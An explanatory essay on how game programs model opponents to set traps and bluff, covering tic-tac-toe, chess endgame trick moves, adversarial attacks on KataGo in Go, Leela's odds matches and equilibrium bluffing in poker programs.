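Donkers reports two measures that Iida and colleagues proposed. The possible gain is the difference between the value opponent-model search predicts and the minimax value. The risk is how far below the minimax value the program can end up if it sticks to its prediction while the opponent plays minimax with the program's own judgement. In the example with 7, 8 and 6, both are 1.

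None of the traps described so far carries any risk, because every move in them is also a minimax move. But a program that relies on its model of the child can also take risks. Suppose that after 1, 5 and 9 the child plays the edge at 2, which threatens to complete the middle column at 8. A minimax program would block at 8. The program could instead take 7, which threatens both 4 and 8. If the child blocks at 4, the program completes the bottom row at 8 and wins. If the child plays 8, the child wins at once. If a draw is worth halfway between a win and a loss, the program can gain as much as it can lose relative to a draw, so the gamble is worthwhile only when the child is more likely than not to overlook 8.

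There is some experimental evidence that wrong models of opponents hurt a player's results. Carmel and Markovitch (1994) report in *The M* Algorithm* that modelling the opponent can help, but that an inaccurate model can do harm. Sturtevant and Bowling measured the effect in a three-player version of the card game Spades in which everyone's cards were visible. Players who tried to avoid surplus tricks won 59 per cent of games against players who took as many tricks as possible, provided that they modelled those opponents correctly. When they assumed that everyone played as they did, they won only 44 per cent. The figures do not carry over directly to Tic-tac-toe, because a three-player game has no minimax guarantee of the same strength.

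Sturtevant and Bowling judge that in two-player games the benefit of modelling the opponent has not outweighed the shallower search that comes with it. Tic-tac-toe doesn't have this problem, because even a slow program can search the whole game.

### A trap for children

In *How to beat little kids at tic-tac-toe*, the programmer Bram Cohen gives a tongue-in-cheek account of the same idea. The opponent is a child who has worked out how to draw and is proud of it. Cohen recommends opening on an edge, which the child will have practised least, and specifically on the bottom edge. He reasons that children learning to read English scan from the top left, so they will study the bottom edge last. If the child replies in the centre, he suggests an upper corner or a middle edge, preferably on the right for the same reason.

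Cohen calls the edge opening "suboptimal", although by minimax it draws like the others. He gives no record of games to support his account, but he does use a real opponent model, based on what a child has probably practised. Under this model the edge is the best opening, whereas there was no reason to choose it against the random opponent or the centre-taking opponent.

The second move shows again why counting losing replies is not enough. After the program plays 8 and the child plays 5, a move to 6 prepares a fork at 9. Of the child's six possible replies, 1, 2 and 4 lose. A move to 3 is a weaker trap, with two losing replies. Under Jansen's rule, the program would reject both and play a lower corner such as 7, after which five of the six replies lose. But 7 threatens to complete the bottom row, and any child who knows how to block will find the one safe reply. Every move after that is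 forced until the game is drawn. The move to 6 is the better trap for this child, even though it leaves more safe replies, because the danger is less obvious.

### Whether the trap deceives anyone

Nothing in the game is hidden, so the child can be wrong only about which replies are safe or what the program intends. Another of Cohen's examples shows that a game can be hard to understand even when everything is visible. Two players take turns choosing different numbers from one to nine, and the first to hold three that add up to fifteen wins. Most people find this confusing, although it is the same game as Tic-tac-toe with the numbers arranged in a magic square.

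The trap mostly exploits an error the child already had. The child preferred corners before the game began, and the program found a position in which that preference loses. Opponent-model search can do little else, because its estimate of the opponent's judgement, W, stays the same throughout the game, and neither rule represents a move changing how the opponent judges positions. W is therefore not a belief model in the full sense.

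The child had no opinion about this position until the program created it, so the belief that corner 3 is safe is new, and the program steered the game there because of that belief. This makes the trap look more like a misleading move. But unlike a poker bet with a weak hand, which suggests something false about the cards, the marks on the board are exactly what they appear to be, and the child could work out the danger from them.

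The definitions of deception give different results here too. Ward and colleagues' definition would probably include the trap, because the child acts as though the corner were safe and the program is aiming for that reply. The traditional definition also requires the deceiver to have caused the false belief, so under it the trap is at most a doubtful case.

A false belief about the program's intentions could make the trap more clearly misleading. A child might take an edge opening as a sign that the other player is careless, and stop looking for danger. A program that chose the edge to cause that false belief would need a belief model that predicts what the child infers from the opening, whereas Cohen's advice depends only on the child's lack of practice.

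### When the opponent learns the game

All these traps stop working once the opponent learns a few safe replies. Taking the centre, or a corner if the centre is gone, is a safe first reply to all nine openings. After that, the child has to learn to spot forks one move before they happen. Each loss helps, because the game is short enough for the child to go back over the moves and find the mistake. Cohen suggests only that an adult may be able to beat the same child more than once.

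In opponent-model search, this learning brings W closer to V. When the two agree everywhere, the move that looks best to the opponent is also the worst for the program. The rule for V then becomes ordinary minimax, and every opening is worth 0 again.

A program that fails to notice that the child has improved is no worse off if it uses its model only to choose between equally good moves. If it also gambles, as with the move to 7 that left the middle column open, it will start losing games it could have drawn. Carmel and Markovitch showed that a program can learn a model of a fixed opponent from that opponent's past moves, often from few examples, but a child who is learning changes how they play. A program that expects to play the same child again might lose on purpose to set up a later win.

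## Go and chess, where everything is visible but too much to work out

Go has about 10^172 possible positions (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*), so no program can work backwards from the finished games as it can in tic-tac-toe. Chess is also far too large for this, apart from endings with only a few pieces left. Programs and people therefore both have to estimate who is winning. To set traps, a program has to predict how the person's estimate will be wrong.

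### A copy of the program as the opponent

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, combined a neural network with a search through possible continuations. KataGo, a strong Go program that anyone can download, works in a similar way. For any position, its network produces a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimated chance of winning (the value). The program then builds a tree of continuations, one "visit" at a time. Each visit follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. In a standard version of this search, the visit takes the move m with the highest score at every position on the way:

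score(m) = Q(m) + c × P(m) × √N ÷ (1 + n(m))

Q(m) is the average value of move m over earlier visits, from the point of view of the player to move. P(m) is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position so far, n(m) is how many of them took this move, and c is a constant. The second term directs visits to moves that have a high policy probability but few visits so far. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so most visits end up on the move with the best average.

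The program uses the same formula and network on the opponent's turns. The opponent it plans against is therefore a copy of itself playing for the opposite result. This is accurate during training, because KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network also predicts the opponent's next move, but Wang and colleagues explain that this prediction is used only to speed up training, not to choose moves.

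Suppose a quiet move gives the program a 50 per cent chance of winning. Another move is a trap. The opponent's one good reply leaves the program with a 45 per cent chance, and any other reply gives it 95 per cent. Against a person who misses the good reply four times in ten, the trap wins 65 per cent of the time. But the search uses the program's own network to choose the opponent's reply, and it soon settles on the good one. If 97 visits in 100 follow that reply, the trap averages 46.5 per cent, so the program plays the quiet move. The other three visits raise the trap's average slightly, but their effect shrinks as the search goes on.

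A program of this kind therefore has no reason to give anything up for a trap. It still plays many moves that people find hard to answer, because the best move against a copy of itself is often hard for a person too. A person who answers such a move wrongly has misjudged the position, but the program did not choose the move for that reason. (In poker, self-play can teach a program to bluff, because a copy of the program can't see its cards either.)

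The copy also affects how the program plays when it is losing badly. Every move then loses against the copy, so all the estimates are close to zero. A move that a person would find hard to answer gets almost the same estimate as an easy one.

### Queen against rook

An early experiment with a different imagined opponent used the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen usually wins with perfect play, but winning can take up to 31 moves, and the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, had programs defend with the rook against human players. The programs could look up the exact number of moves to a win from every position.

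Both standard programs always played a move that delayed the loss as long as possible. When several moves were equally good, one program chose among them at random. The other used the tie-breaking rule described earlier for Tic-tac-toe, choosing the move after which the smallest share of the person's possible replies were best.

Jansen's trick-move programs could also choose a move that would shorten the game by a few moves against perfect play. They looked two moves ahead for each side. On the person's turns, they averaged over all legal replies, giving more weight to those that people seemed to prefer. Jansen had noticed that people with the queen often give check, make short-term threats and restrict the rook's options, but rarely play quiet waiting moves. He set the weights by hand, partly from a study of games between masters.

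The players ranged from unrated amateurs to an International Master, and one was a chess program, ChipTest. They did not know which program they faced. Jansen measured how many moves each reply added to the length of the win. An average below one means the queen's side is making progress.

| | Error against standard programs | Error against trick-move program | The same, minus the moves the program gave up |
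|---|---|---|---|
| First series (program could give up to 4 moves at a time) | 0.99 | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| Second series (up to 3 moves) | 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.99 |

The trick moves made people play worse, and Jansen found the increase in their errors statistically significant. Without ChipTest, the average error still rose from 1.07 to 1.48 in the first series and from 1.01 to 1.30 in the second. But the programs gave up about as much as they gained, so they did no better overall.

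These averages come from only five people, and the second series counts the International Master twice, before and after he studied the ending. After studying, he made only slightly more errors against the trick-move program than against the standard ones. The first series also compared the new program with one that already set traps when it could do so without giving up moves, which may have made the difference look smaller. But giving up moves tends to lead to positions where people make larger errors anyway. Jansen thought this effect was too small to explain the result but did not rule it out by experiment.

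In one position, the program had a rook against an International Master's queen, and its king was in check with two reasonable squares to move to. The better move delayed the loss by one more move, but five of the queen's 30 replies to it were best, and all five made short threats. After the other king move, only one reply was best, and it neither gave check nor threatened anything. The program predicted that a person would take longer to win after this second move, so it played it. The International Master answered with an attractive threat that delayed his win by four moves.

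Haworth (2003), in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, re-examined this position with a simpler model of human error. In his model, players choose a winning move with a probability proportional to d^(−c), where d is the number of moves needed to win and c is the player's skill. A player with c = 0 moves at random, while a player with c = 20 is about 55 times as likely to choose a given move that wins in 18 as one that wins in 22. On this model, the trick move is worth playing only against an opponent whose c is below about 2.7. Haworth estimated that the grandmaster Walter Browne, who played this ending against the program Belle in 1977, had a c above 17 throughout.

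Jansen's master did not move at random, yet he fell for the trick. One reply is weak evidence, but the disagreement probably comes from what the models leave out. The moves of Haworth's model players depend only on how long the win will take, with no preference for checks and threats. A trap for a strong player has to exploit a particular habit, because a strong player makes few random errors.

Haworth's model better supports traps that don't require a weaker move. Belle chose at random among equally good moves against Browne, who failed to win the first game in 50 moves and won the second on the fiftieth. Haworth calculated that better tie-breaking would have gained Belle about a quarter of a move in the second game, which might have been enough for a draw. Lorenz (2006) noted that programs with perfect databases do poorly in tournaments with strong but fallible people. He reported encouraging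 experiments with a search that looks for positions where such players are likely to go wrong.

### Predicting human moves

In the full game of chess, a program cannot look up the true value of a move or a list of human habits. Jansen suggested treating a human opponent as the same program with a shallower search. He illustrated this with a 1991 game in which Vasyl Ivanchuk missed a probable win against Artur Yusupov. The chess program Deep Thought rated Ivanchuk's mistaken move best when it searched six or seven half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), and rated the right move best only when it searched eight or more. A program could therefore use a shallow search to predict the reply and a deep one to judge the result. It would then rate the position before the mistake as much better for Yusupov than minimax did.

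Donkers tested opponent-model search in several games and concluded that it was clearly less applicable than people had expected. Part of the difficulty was getting a good enough model of the opponent. Neural networks have since made this easier for human opponents. In 2020, researchers from the University of Toronto, Cornell and Microsoft released Maia, a set of chess networks that were trained on millions of online games between people. Each network imitates players in one rating band and predicts their exact move about half the time. A later version, Maia-2, covers all ratings with a single network. KataGo's developers have also released a network that imitates Go players of a chosen rank.

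A planner could use such a network for the person's turns and a strong engine to judge the resulting positions. In the example with the quiet move, the planner would predict the mistake that a person makes four times in ten. Such a network is closer to a very detailed frequency table than to a belief model. It can predict that a player will probably take a pawn that looks free, but it doesn't represent whether the player thinks the pawn is safe, has run out of time to think, or is gambling.

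Maia is a chess network built to play and teach in a human way. Because it imitates people, it also makes their mistakes, and traps come in only if another program uses Maia as a model of its opponent and plans against it.

### Playing from a deficit

In odds games, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. An ordinary self-play program is poorly suited to them because it evaluates its position as losing against a copy of itself. Developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that also learned by self-play, have tuned versions of it for such games. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, connects one of Leela's early matches, against the grandmaster David Navara, with "WDL Contempt". Chess programmers use "contempt" to mean a setting that assumes a weaker opponent. WDL stands for win, draw and loss, whose probabilities the setting adjusts.

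Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event where people playing Leela had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela started 31 games without one of its rooks, and won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents ranged from strong club players to an International Master. In faster games at the same odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost nine.

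Leela usually won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something. The people who beat it simplified the position. Everyone who won at rook odds scored at least 97 per cent on an automatic measure of accuracy, and some players who scored above 90 per cent still lost.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports on an even larger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Grandmasters, International Masters and one national master played more than 400 games in which they had three minutes plus one second a move. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong outscored Leela, by 20 points to 14. Leela often steered games into closed positions, where it was hard to see how to win without giving material back. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average. The organiser, Larry Kaufman, expected it to do noticeably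 worse with longer time limits.

Neither event compared this version with an ordinary Leela playing from the same deficit, so it isn't clear how much the opponent model contributed. The model did have a visible drawback. The program assumes that its opponents are strong enough to score half the points at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. In Jerusalem, weaker players accepted these draws while stronger players kept playing, and Leela's results were better against titled players than its overall score would suggest.

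KataGo has a handicap setting with a similar purpose. In some of its training games, one side searches more than the other, and the network learns to account for this. In a handicap game, the program can then choose moves as though it will search more than its opponent.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's highest-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, in its most recent test against a top player. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours a game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

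The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes Shin on KataGo: "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." One would expect this from a program that plans as if its opponent were its equal, although it isn't clear whether KataGo used its handicap setting.

The second game, which Shin won by 4.5 points, also fits this description. It began with a standard sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* attributes the choice to KataGo, while Yangcheng Evening News attributes it to Shin, who wanted to leave less room for a comeback. Either way, KataGo followed a sequence that removed many chances for Shin to make mistakes. A program planning against a model of Shin would have had reason to avoid it.

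The first game, which KataGo won, is more ambiguous. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* describes an unusual early move by KataGo that Shin thought was about a one-point mistake. Shin said it made a month of preparation useless. A planner might make a small sacrifice for exactly this effect, but nothing suggests that KataGo predicted Shin's preparation or his surprise. It may simply have rated the move as good.

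### Searching against a model of KataGo

Wang and colleagues kept most of KataGo's training method but changed the opponent. Their program, the adversary, learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary's search works much like KataGo's on its own turns, but on the victim's turns it draws a reply at random from the victim's own policy. The adversary can run the victim's network on any position but cannot look inside it.

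This opponent model is inaccurate when the victim searches before it moves. A fuller version simulates the victim's whole search at every turn, but this multiplies the computation required by the size of that search. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the simple version. The adversary began with a random network and played against stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary, which found a better one. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The second adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures it.

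| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the version of KataGo with the passing trick blocked. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly. Researchers can read KataGo's mistaken estimate directly from its network, which they can't do with a poker player's belief.

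The adversary's search did not use that estimate. It predicted KataGo's moves, so it had a model of its opponent but not of its opponent's beliefs. Its training also did not reward deception. KataGo, which planned against a copy of itself, learned to play Go extremely well. The adversary learned by similar methods but planned against a fixed opponent, and it learned a trick that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

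The trick did not depend on looking far ahead. With more than 600 search visits per move, the adversary did no better and possibly slightly worse. Its trained network apparently already contained most of the strategy, and the search during the game only helped carry it out.

### Attempts at defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47 per cent of games against a network using 4,096 visits a move, again by capturing a ring.

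Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. One defence was further training by KataGo's developers. An adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the project's website, gives its win rate as 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

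A different adversary won without using rings. It led the December 2023 network to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from recapturing. This won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

As a second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo network usually beat the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A newly trained adversary won 81 per cent at 512 visits, using less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the network it attacked. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that its win rate fell to 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

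The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, but the ring attack beat it too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is self-play, in which the program trains against a copy of itself. If so, self-play would explain both why KataGo does not set traps and why it falls for the ring attack. The copy misjudges rings in the same way, so it rarely exploits the mistake during training.

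### What KataGo's losses suggest about people

The attack does not work on people. Tseng and colleagues say that humans can easily handle the positions correctly and that even novices can learn the defence. But a Go expert on Wang's team learned to use the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing online without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

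To attack a person in the same way, a program would need to practise at length against an accurate, unchanging copy of that person. A network such as Maia could stand in for the copy, but Maia learned from ordinary games, so its predictions are probably least reliable in the strange positions that an adversary would look for. The adversary might then learn to exploit the network's errors instead of the person's. Similarly, when Wang's adversary played two other strong Go programs without further training, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against the other.

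The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a planner could trap people, but they show that ordinary reward and a good enough model of the opponent can produce a trap that nobody designed. Great skill and confidence are also poor protection, because the trap led KataGo into positions that it was bad at judging. The human losses in Jansen's experiment and at rook odds look more ordinary, because those players followed a habit that usually works or missed something in a complicated position.

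### Whether a visible position can deceive

As in Tic-tac-toe, a player who falls into a trap in Go or chess could see all the evidence on the board. But nobody can work out most positions in Go, so players judge by appearance, such as whether a group has a shape that is usually safe. If a program makes a move because a position will look safe to an opponent who can't work out that it isn't, it relies on that opponent's false belief in much the same way as a bluffer does.

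The trick move fits Ward and colleagues' definition of deception fairly well. The program's database showed that the tempting reply was poor, and the program chose its move to get a reply of that kind. The master then acted as though the reply were good. The move was also misleading in the indirect sense, like the bluff from a frequency table. It is less clear that the move was deceptive under the traditional definition, because the master's habit of making threats caused much of the error.

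Making a position complicated usually doesn't deceive the opponent. A player who knows they are confused and overlooks a threat has not necessarily formed a false belief that the program's plan depended on. Leela's chaotic positions mostly seem to be of this kind. The closed positions may be closer to deception if they lead people to think a won game can't be won, but the results do not show what those players believed.

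One kind of deception in Go would be much closer to a bluff, because it would rely on the opponent not being able to see what the program has worked out. Yangcheng Evening News observes that when an AI starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group undefended, a human opponent is almost certain that it has an answer ready. A program with a belief model could therefore start a fight that it expected to lose against correct play, because the person would trust it and back down. KataGo would gain nothing from doing this against a copy of itself, which would evaluate the fight the same way and would not back down.

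Full visibility therefore rules out lying about the stones but not every kind of deception. Whether a move is deceptive depends on whether the program would have made it against an opponent who judged the position correctly. KataGo's normal search looks for moves that are good against such an opponent. Jansen's program would not have played its trick move against one, because the trick lost it a move against correct play.

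## Poker, where the cards are hidden

A trap in Tic-tac-toe or Go works only if the opponent misjudges a position they can see, but a bluff in poker can be profitable even against an opponent who makes no mistakes and knows exactly how often the program bluffs. Bluffing could therefore help Libratus even though it kept no statistics on its opponents.

### Why the best play includes bluffs

Suppose that on the last round of betting, the program has either a strong hand, which will win if both players show their cards, or a weak one, which will lose. The opponent has a middling hand and can't tell which the program has. The pot contains P chips. The program can check, in which case both players show their cards, or bet B chips, in which case the opponent calls or folds.

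An opponent who calls wins P + B from a bluff and loses B to a strong hand, while folding earns nothing. If x is the share of the program's bets that are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good when:

x × (P + B) = (1 − x) × B, which gives x = B ÷ (P + 2B)

When the program bets the size of the pot, one-third of those bets should be bluffs. If it bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold, and if it bluffs more often, the opponent should always call.

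The opponent's calling frequency follows in the same way. A bluff wins P when the opponent folds and loses B when the opponent calls. If the opponent calls with probability c, bluffing with a weak hand is exactly as good as checking it when:

(1 − c) × P = c × B, which gives c = P ÷ (P + B)

| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
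| The pot | 33% | 50% |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% |

Suppose the pot and the bet are both 100 chips, and the program's hand is equally likely to be strong or weak. To make a third of its bets bluffs, the program should bet all its strong hands and half its weak ones. If it never bluffed, an opponent who knew this would fold to every bet. The program would then win the 100 chips only when its hand was strong, for an average of 50 a hand. If it bluffed with every weak hand, the opponent would call every bet. The program would win 200 half the time and lose 100 the other half, which also averages 50. If it bluffs with half its weak hands, it averages 75, however often the opponent calls.

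The extra 25 chips come from the strong hands, which average 150 chips instead of 100 because the opponent now has to call sometimes. When the opponent calls half the time, a bluff averages zero, the same as checking a weak hand.

### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn's three-card game from 1950 is a very small complete game with the same structure. The deck contains a King, a Queen and a Jack. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player checks or bets one chip, and if the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

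The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which is to bet or call with every King, call with a Queen one time in three, and bluff with a Jack one time in three after a check. The first player can choose any number a from zero to one-third. They bet a Jack with probability a and a King with probability 3a. They always check a Queen, and if the second player then bets, they call with probability a + 1/3.

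These numbers agree with the formulas. The pot is two chips and the bet is one, so a quarter of bets should be bluffs, and the first player does bet one Jack for every three Kings. The second player should also call two-thirds of bluffs. When the first player bluffs with a Jack, the second player is equally likely to hold a King, and always call, or a Queen, and call a third of the time, which averages to two-thirds.

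At equilibrium, the first player can avoid bluffing by choosing a = 0 and never opening the betting, but the second player has to bluff sometimes. The second player wins an average of one-eighteenth of a chip per hand this way. If the second player stopped bluffing but changed nothing else, a first player who knew this would fold every Queen to a bet, and the second player would lose an average of one-eighteenth of a chip per hand.

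### An opponent who knows the strategy

In the example with 100 chips, suppose the opponent knows that the program bluffs with half its weak hands. Before the program acts, they think its hand is equally likely to be strong or weak. After a bet, they put the chance of a strong hand at two-thirds, which is correct for that strategy. If the hand is weak, the bet has moved them further from the truth. But after a check, they know the hand is weak. Averaged over all hands, the probability they give to the hand's actual strength rises from 50 to 67 per cent, so the program's play informs them overall. A program that never bluffed would raise it to 100 per cent.

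*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) makes a related point by imagining a card game with a referee. Each player has one of 52 cards, but only the referee sees them. On their turn, players announce how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each card they might hold. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everyone can apply Bayes' rule to the announcements, so all players always agree on how likely each player is to hold each card.

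The researchers point out that the referee's game is strategically identical to the ordinary game if the ordinary players know each other's strategies. A player in the referee's game would therefore still announce some chance of raising with a bad card. The opponent hears the exact odds of a bluff but can't tell whether a particular raise is one.

### How programs learn to bluff

The main poker programs use versions of counterfactual regret minimisation. A program starts by playing at random against itself. After a simulated hand, it works out how much more it would have earned from each action it didn't take, and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its regret. It then chooses actions with higher regret more often. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium.

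In the example, when the simulated opponent folds too often, bluffing is more profitable than checking, so the program's regret for not bluffing grows and it bluffs more. The opponent's regret for not calling then grows, so it calls more. Their average strategies converge to the program bluffing with half its weak hands and the opponent calling half the program's bets. The program learns this without being told to bluff or shown human games. Libratus and the six-player Pluribus both learned their basic strategies this way, and Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate that the computing for Pluribus would have cost about $144.

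The search that KataGo uses in Go would not find how often to bluff in poker. It gives each position a single value, but the value of a poker bet depends on how often the program would make that bet with other hands. If a simulated opponent calls exactly half the time whatever the program does, bluffing and checking both earn zero, so the search has no basis for choosing whether to bluff always, never or half the time. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who plays each option a third of the time, always playing rock does as well as any other strategy, but it loses if the opponent switches to paper.

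Pluribus deals with this by letting its simulated opponents switch strategies. At the point where its search stops looking ahead, each player can choose one of four strategies for the rest of the hand: the basic strategy, or a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus plans to bluff too much, an opponent in the search can switch to the version that calls more. This is a kind of opponent model, but it represents what any player might do rather than what a particular player is likely to do.

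### Keeping track of possible hands

To balance its bluffs, a program has to track what its earlier bets suggest about its cards. Poker players call the set of hands that someone might hold, with a probability for each, that player's range. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduces a program of the same name that updates its own range by Bayes' rule after each action it takes, using the probability that it would have taken that action with each possible hand.

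DeepStack keeps a range for its own cards, which represents what an opponent who knew its strategy would believe about them. This is close to a belief model, but it models the beliefs of an ideal player rather than those of the person at the table. DeepStack doesn't keep a range for the person's cards during the hand. It stores an estimate of how much the person could expect to win with each possible hand, and it doesn't update those estimates when the person acts. When DeepStack searches, it uses ranges for both players, but it recomputes them each time.

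Pluribus also calculates how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each hand it could hold. It then plans an action for each of those hands and plays the action for its real hand.

ReBeL, the program from Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, treats both players' ranges, the probabilities of the cards each might hold, as part of the position. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. Suppose the first player bets every King and a third of their Jacks, and otherwise checks. After a check, that player has a Jack with probability 40 per cent, a Queen with probability 60 per cent, and never a King. The second player has a Jack, Queen or King with probabilities of 30, 20 and 50 per cent. The position to evaluate consists of the check and both sets of probabilities. The check alone doesn't determine the position's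 value, because a first player who never bets could still have a King after checking.

During training, ReBeL assumes that both players know each other's strategies. In a match, the opponent's strategy is hidden, so ReBeL picks one round of its calculations at random, as it does in training, and acts as though everyone were playing the strategies from that round. Brown and colleagues prove that this method approximates equilibrium play on average and that it needs no information about how the opponent plays.

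Libratus had a "self-improver" that used its opponents' moves to decide which missing parts of its own strategy to fill in (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). It filled them in with game-theoretic play and did not look for weaknesses in how the professionals played.

### What the matches showed

All four programs beat professionals without modelling individual humans. The table gives their winnings per 1,000 hands, measured in big blinds. A big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand. All the results except Libratus's include a statistical correction for luck.

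| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Average win | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 | Under 25 |
| Libratus | 4 professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | 39 |
| Pluribus, one copy | 5 professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Pluribus, five copies | 2 professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |
| ReBeL | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 | 69 |

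Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The figures are a poor guide to which program is best, because the opponents differed. Only 11 of DeepStack's 33 opponents completed the 3,000 hands the researchers asked for. Those 11 lost less, an average of 394, and DeepStack's win over the best of them was not statistically significant. ReBeL won its 165 against Kim, an unusually strong player who lost to Libratus by only 29, with a standard error of 78, and did better against it than its other three opponents. The Gradient's *Libratus* reports that the program's overall win was statistically significant at 99.98 per cent. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker, since its 48 is slightly less than two standard errors from zero.

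The matches show that a program can beat professionals while choosing its bluffs without a model of the person it faces. The professionals did not necessarily lose because the bluffs fooled them. In the example with 100 chips, the equilibrium program averages 75 whether the opponent folds too much or calls too much, so it gains nothing when a person misjudges how often it bluffs. It gains from other errors, such as calling with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff. None of the reported results separates these errors or measures how much bluffing contributed.

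### Adding a model of the opponent

Suppose the program now predicts how often a particular person will fold to a bet of 100 into a pot of 100. If the person folds 60 per cent of the time, a bluff with a worthless hand earns 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 chips on average. If the person folds 40 per cent of the time, it loses 20. A program that trusts its model will therefore bluff with every weak hand against the first person and with none against the second. With strong and weak hands equally likely, its average winnings are:

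| Weak hands it bluffs with | Person folds 60% | Person folds 40% | Opponent knows the strategy and replies as well as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| Half | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| All | 80 | 70 | 50 |

Compared with equilibrium play, the program gains five chips a hand if its prediction is correct and loses 25 if the opponent has anticipated its change of strategy. Small errors in the prediction also matter, because the program bluffs with every weak hand if it predicts a folding rate of 51 per cent, but never bluffs if it predicts 49 per cent.

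Brown and colleagues give a similar example from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which games involving scissors count double. At equilibrium, players choose rock and paper 40 per cent of the time each, and scissors 20 per cent. In the example, a program predicts that its opponent will play rock 40.01 per cent of the time and paper 39.99 per cent. If it acts on this prediction, it plays paper every time, and an opponent who realises this can play scissors every time.

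The constant bluffing also depends on the person making a mistake, which equilibrium bluffing does not. If the program bets all its hands, half its bets are bluffs, and calling would earn the person an average of 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 50 chips. Each fold gives up that average gain, whereas at equilibrium calling would earn zero on average, the same as folding. The person who folds 60 per cent of the time may have a reasonable belief about how most players bluff, but the program profits because that belief is false for it.

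### Choosing a model with little evidence

Building a good model of an individual player is difficult. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that existing methods for exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games. They added that a program could start at equilibrium and shift gradually as it learned about a person, but that doing so usually lets an opponent exploit it by changing strategy.

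One response is to make a general assumption about opponents. Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian compared two extreme assumptions in *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*, using several games, including kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see each other's pieces. A "paranoid" program assumed that the opponent would always find the reply that was worst for the program, as though the opponent knew exactly what the program was going to do. An "overconfident" program assumed that the opponent moved at random. The overconfident program did better in every game, and its advantage grew as the players received less information.

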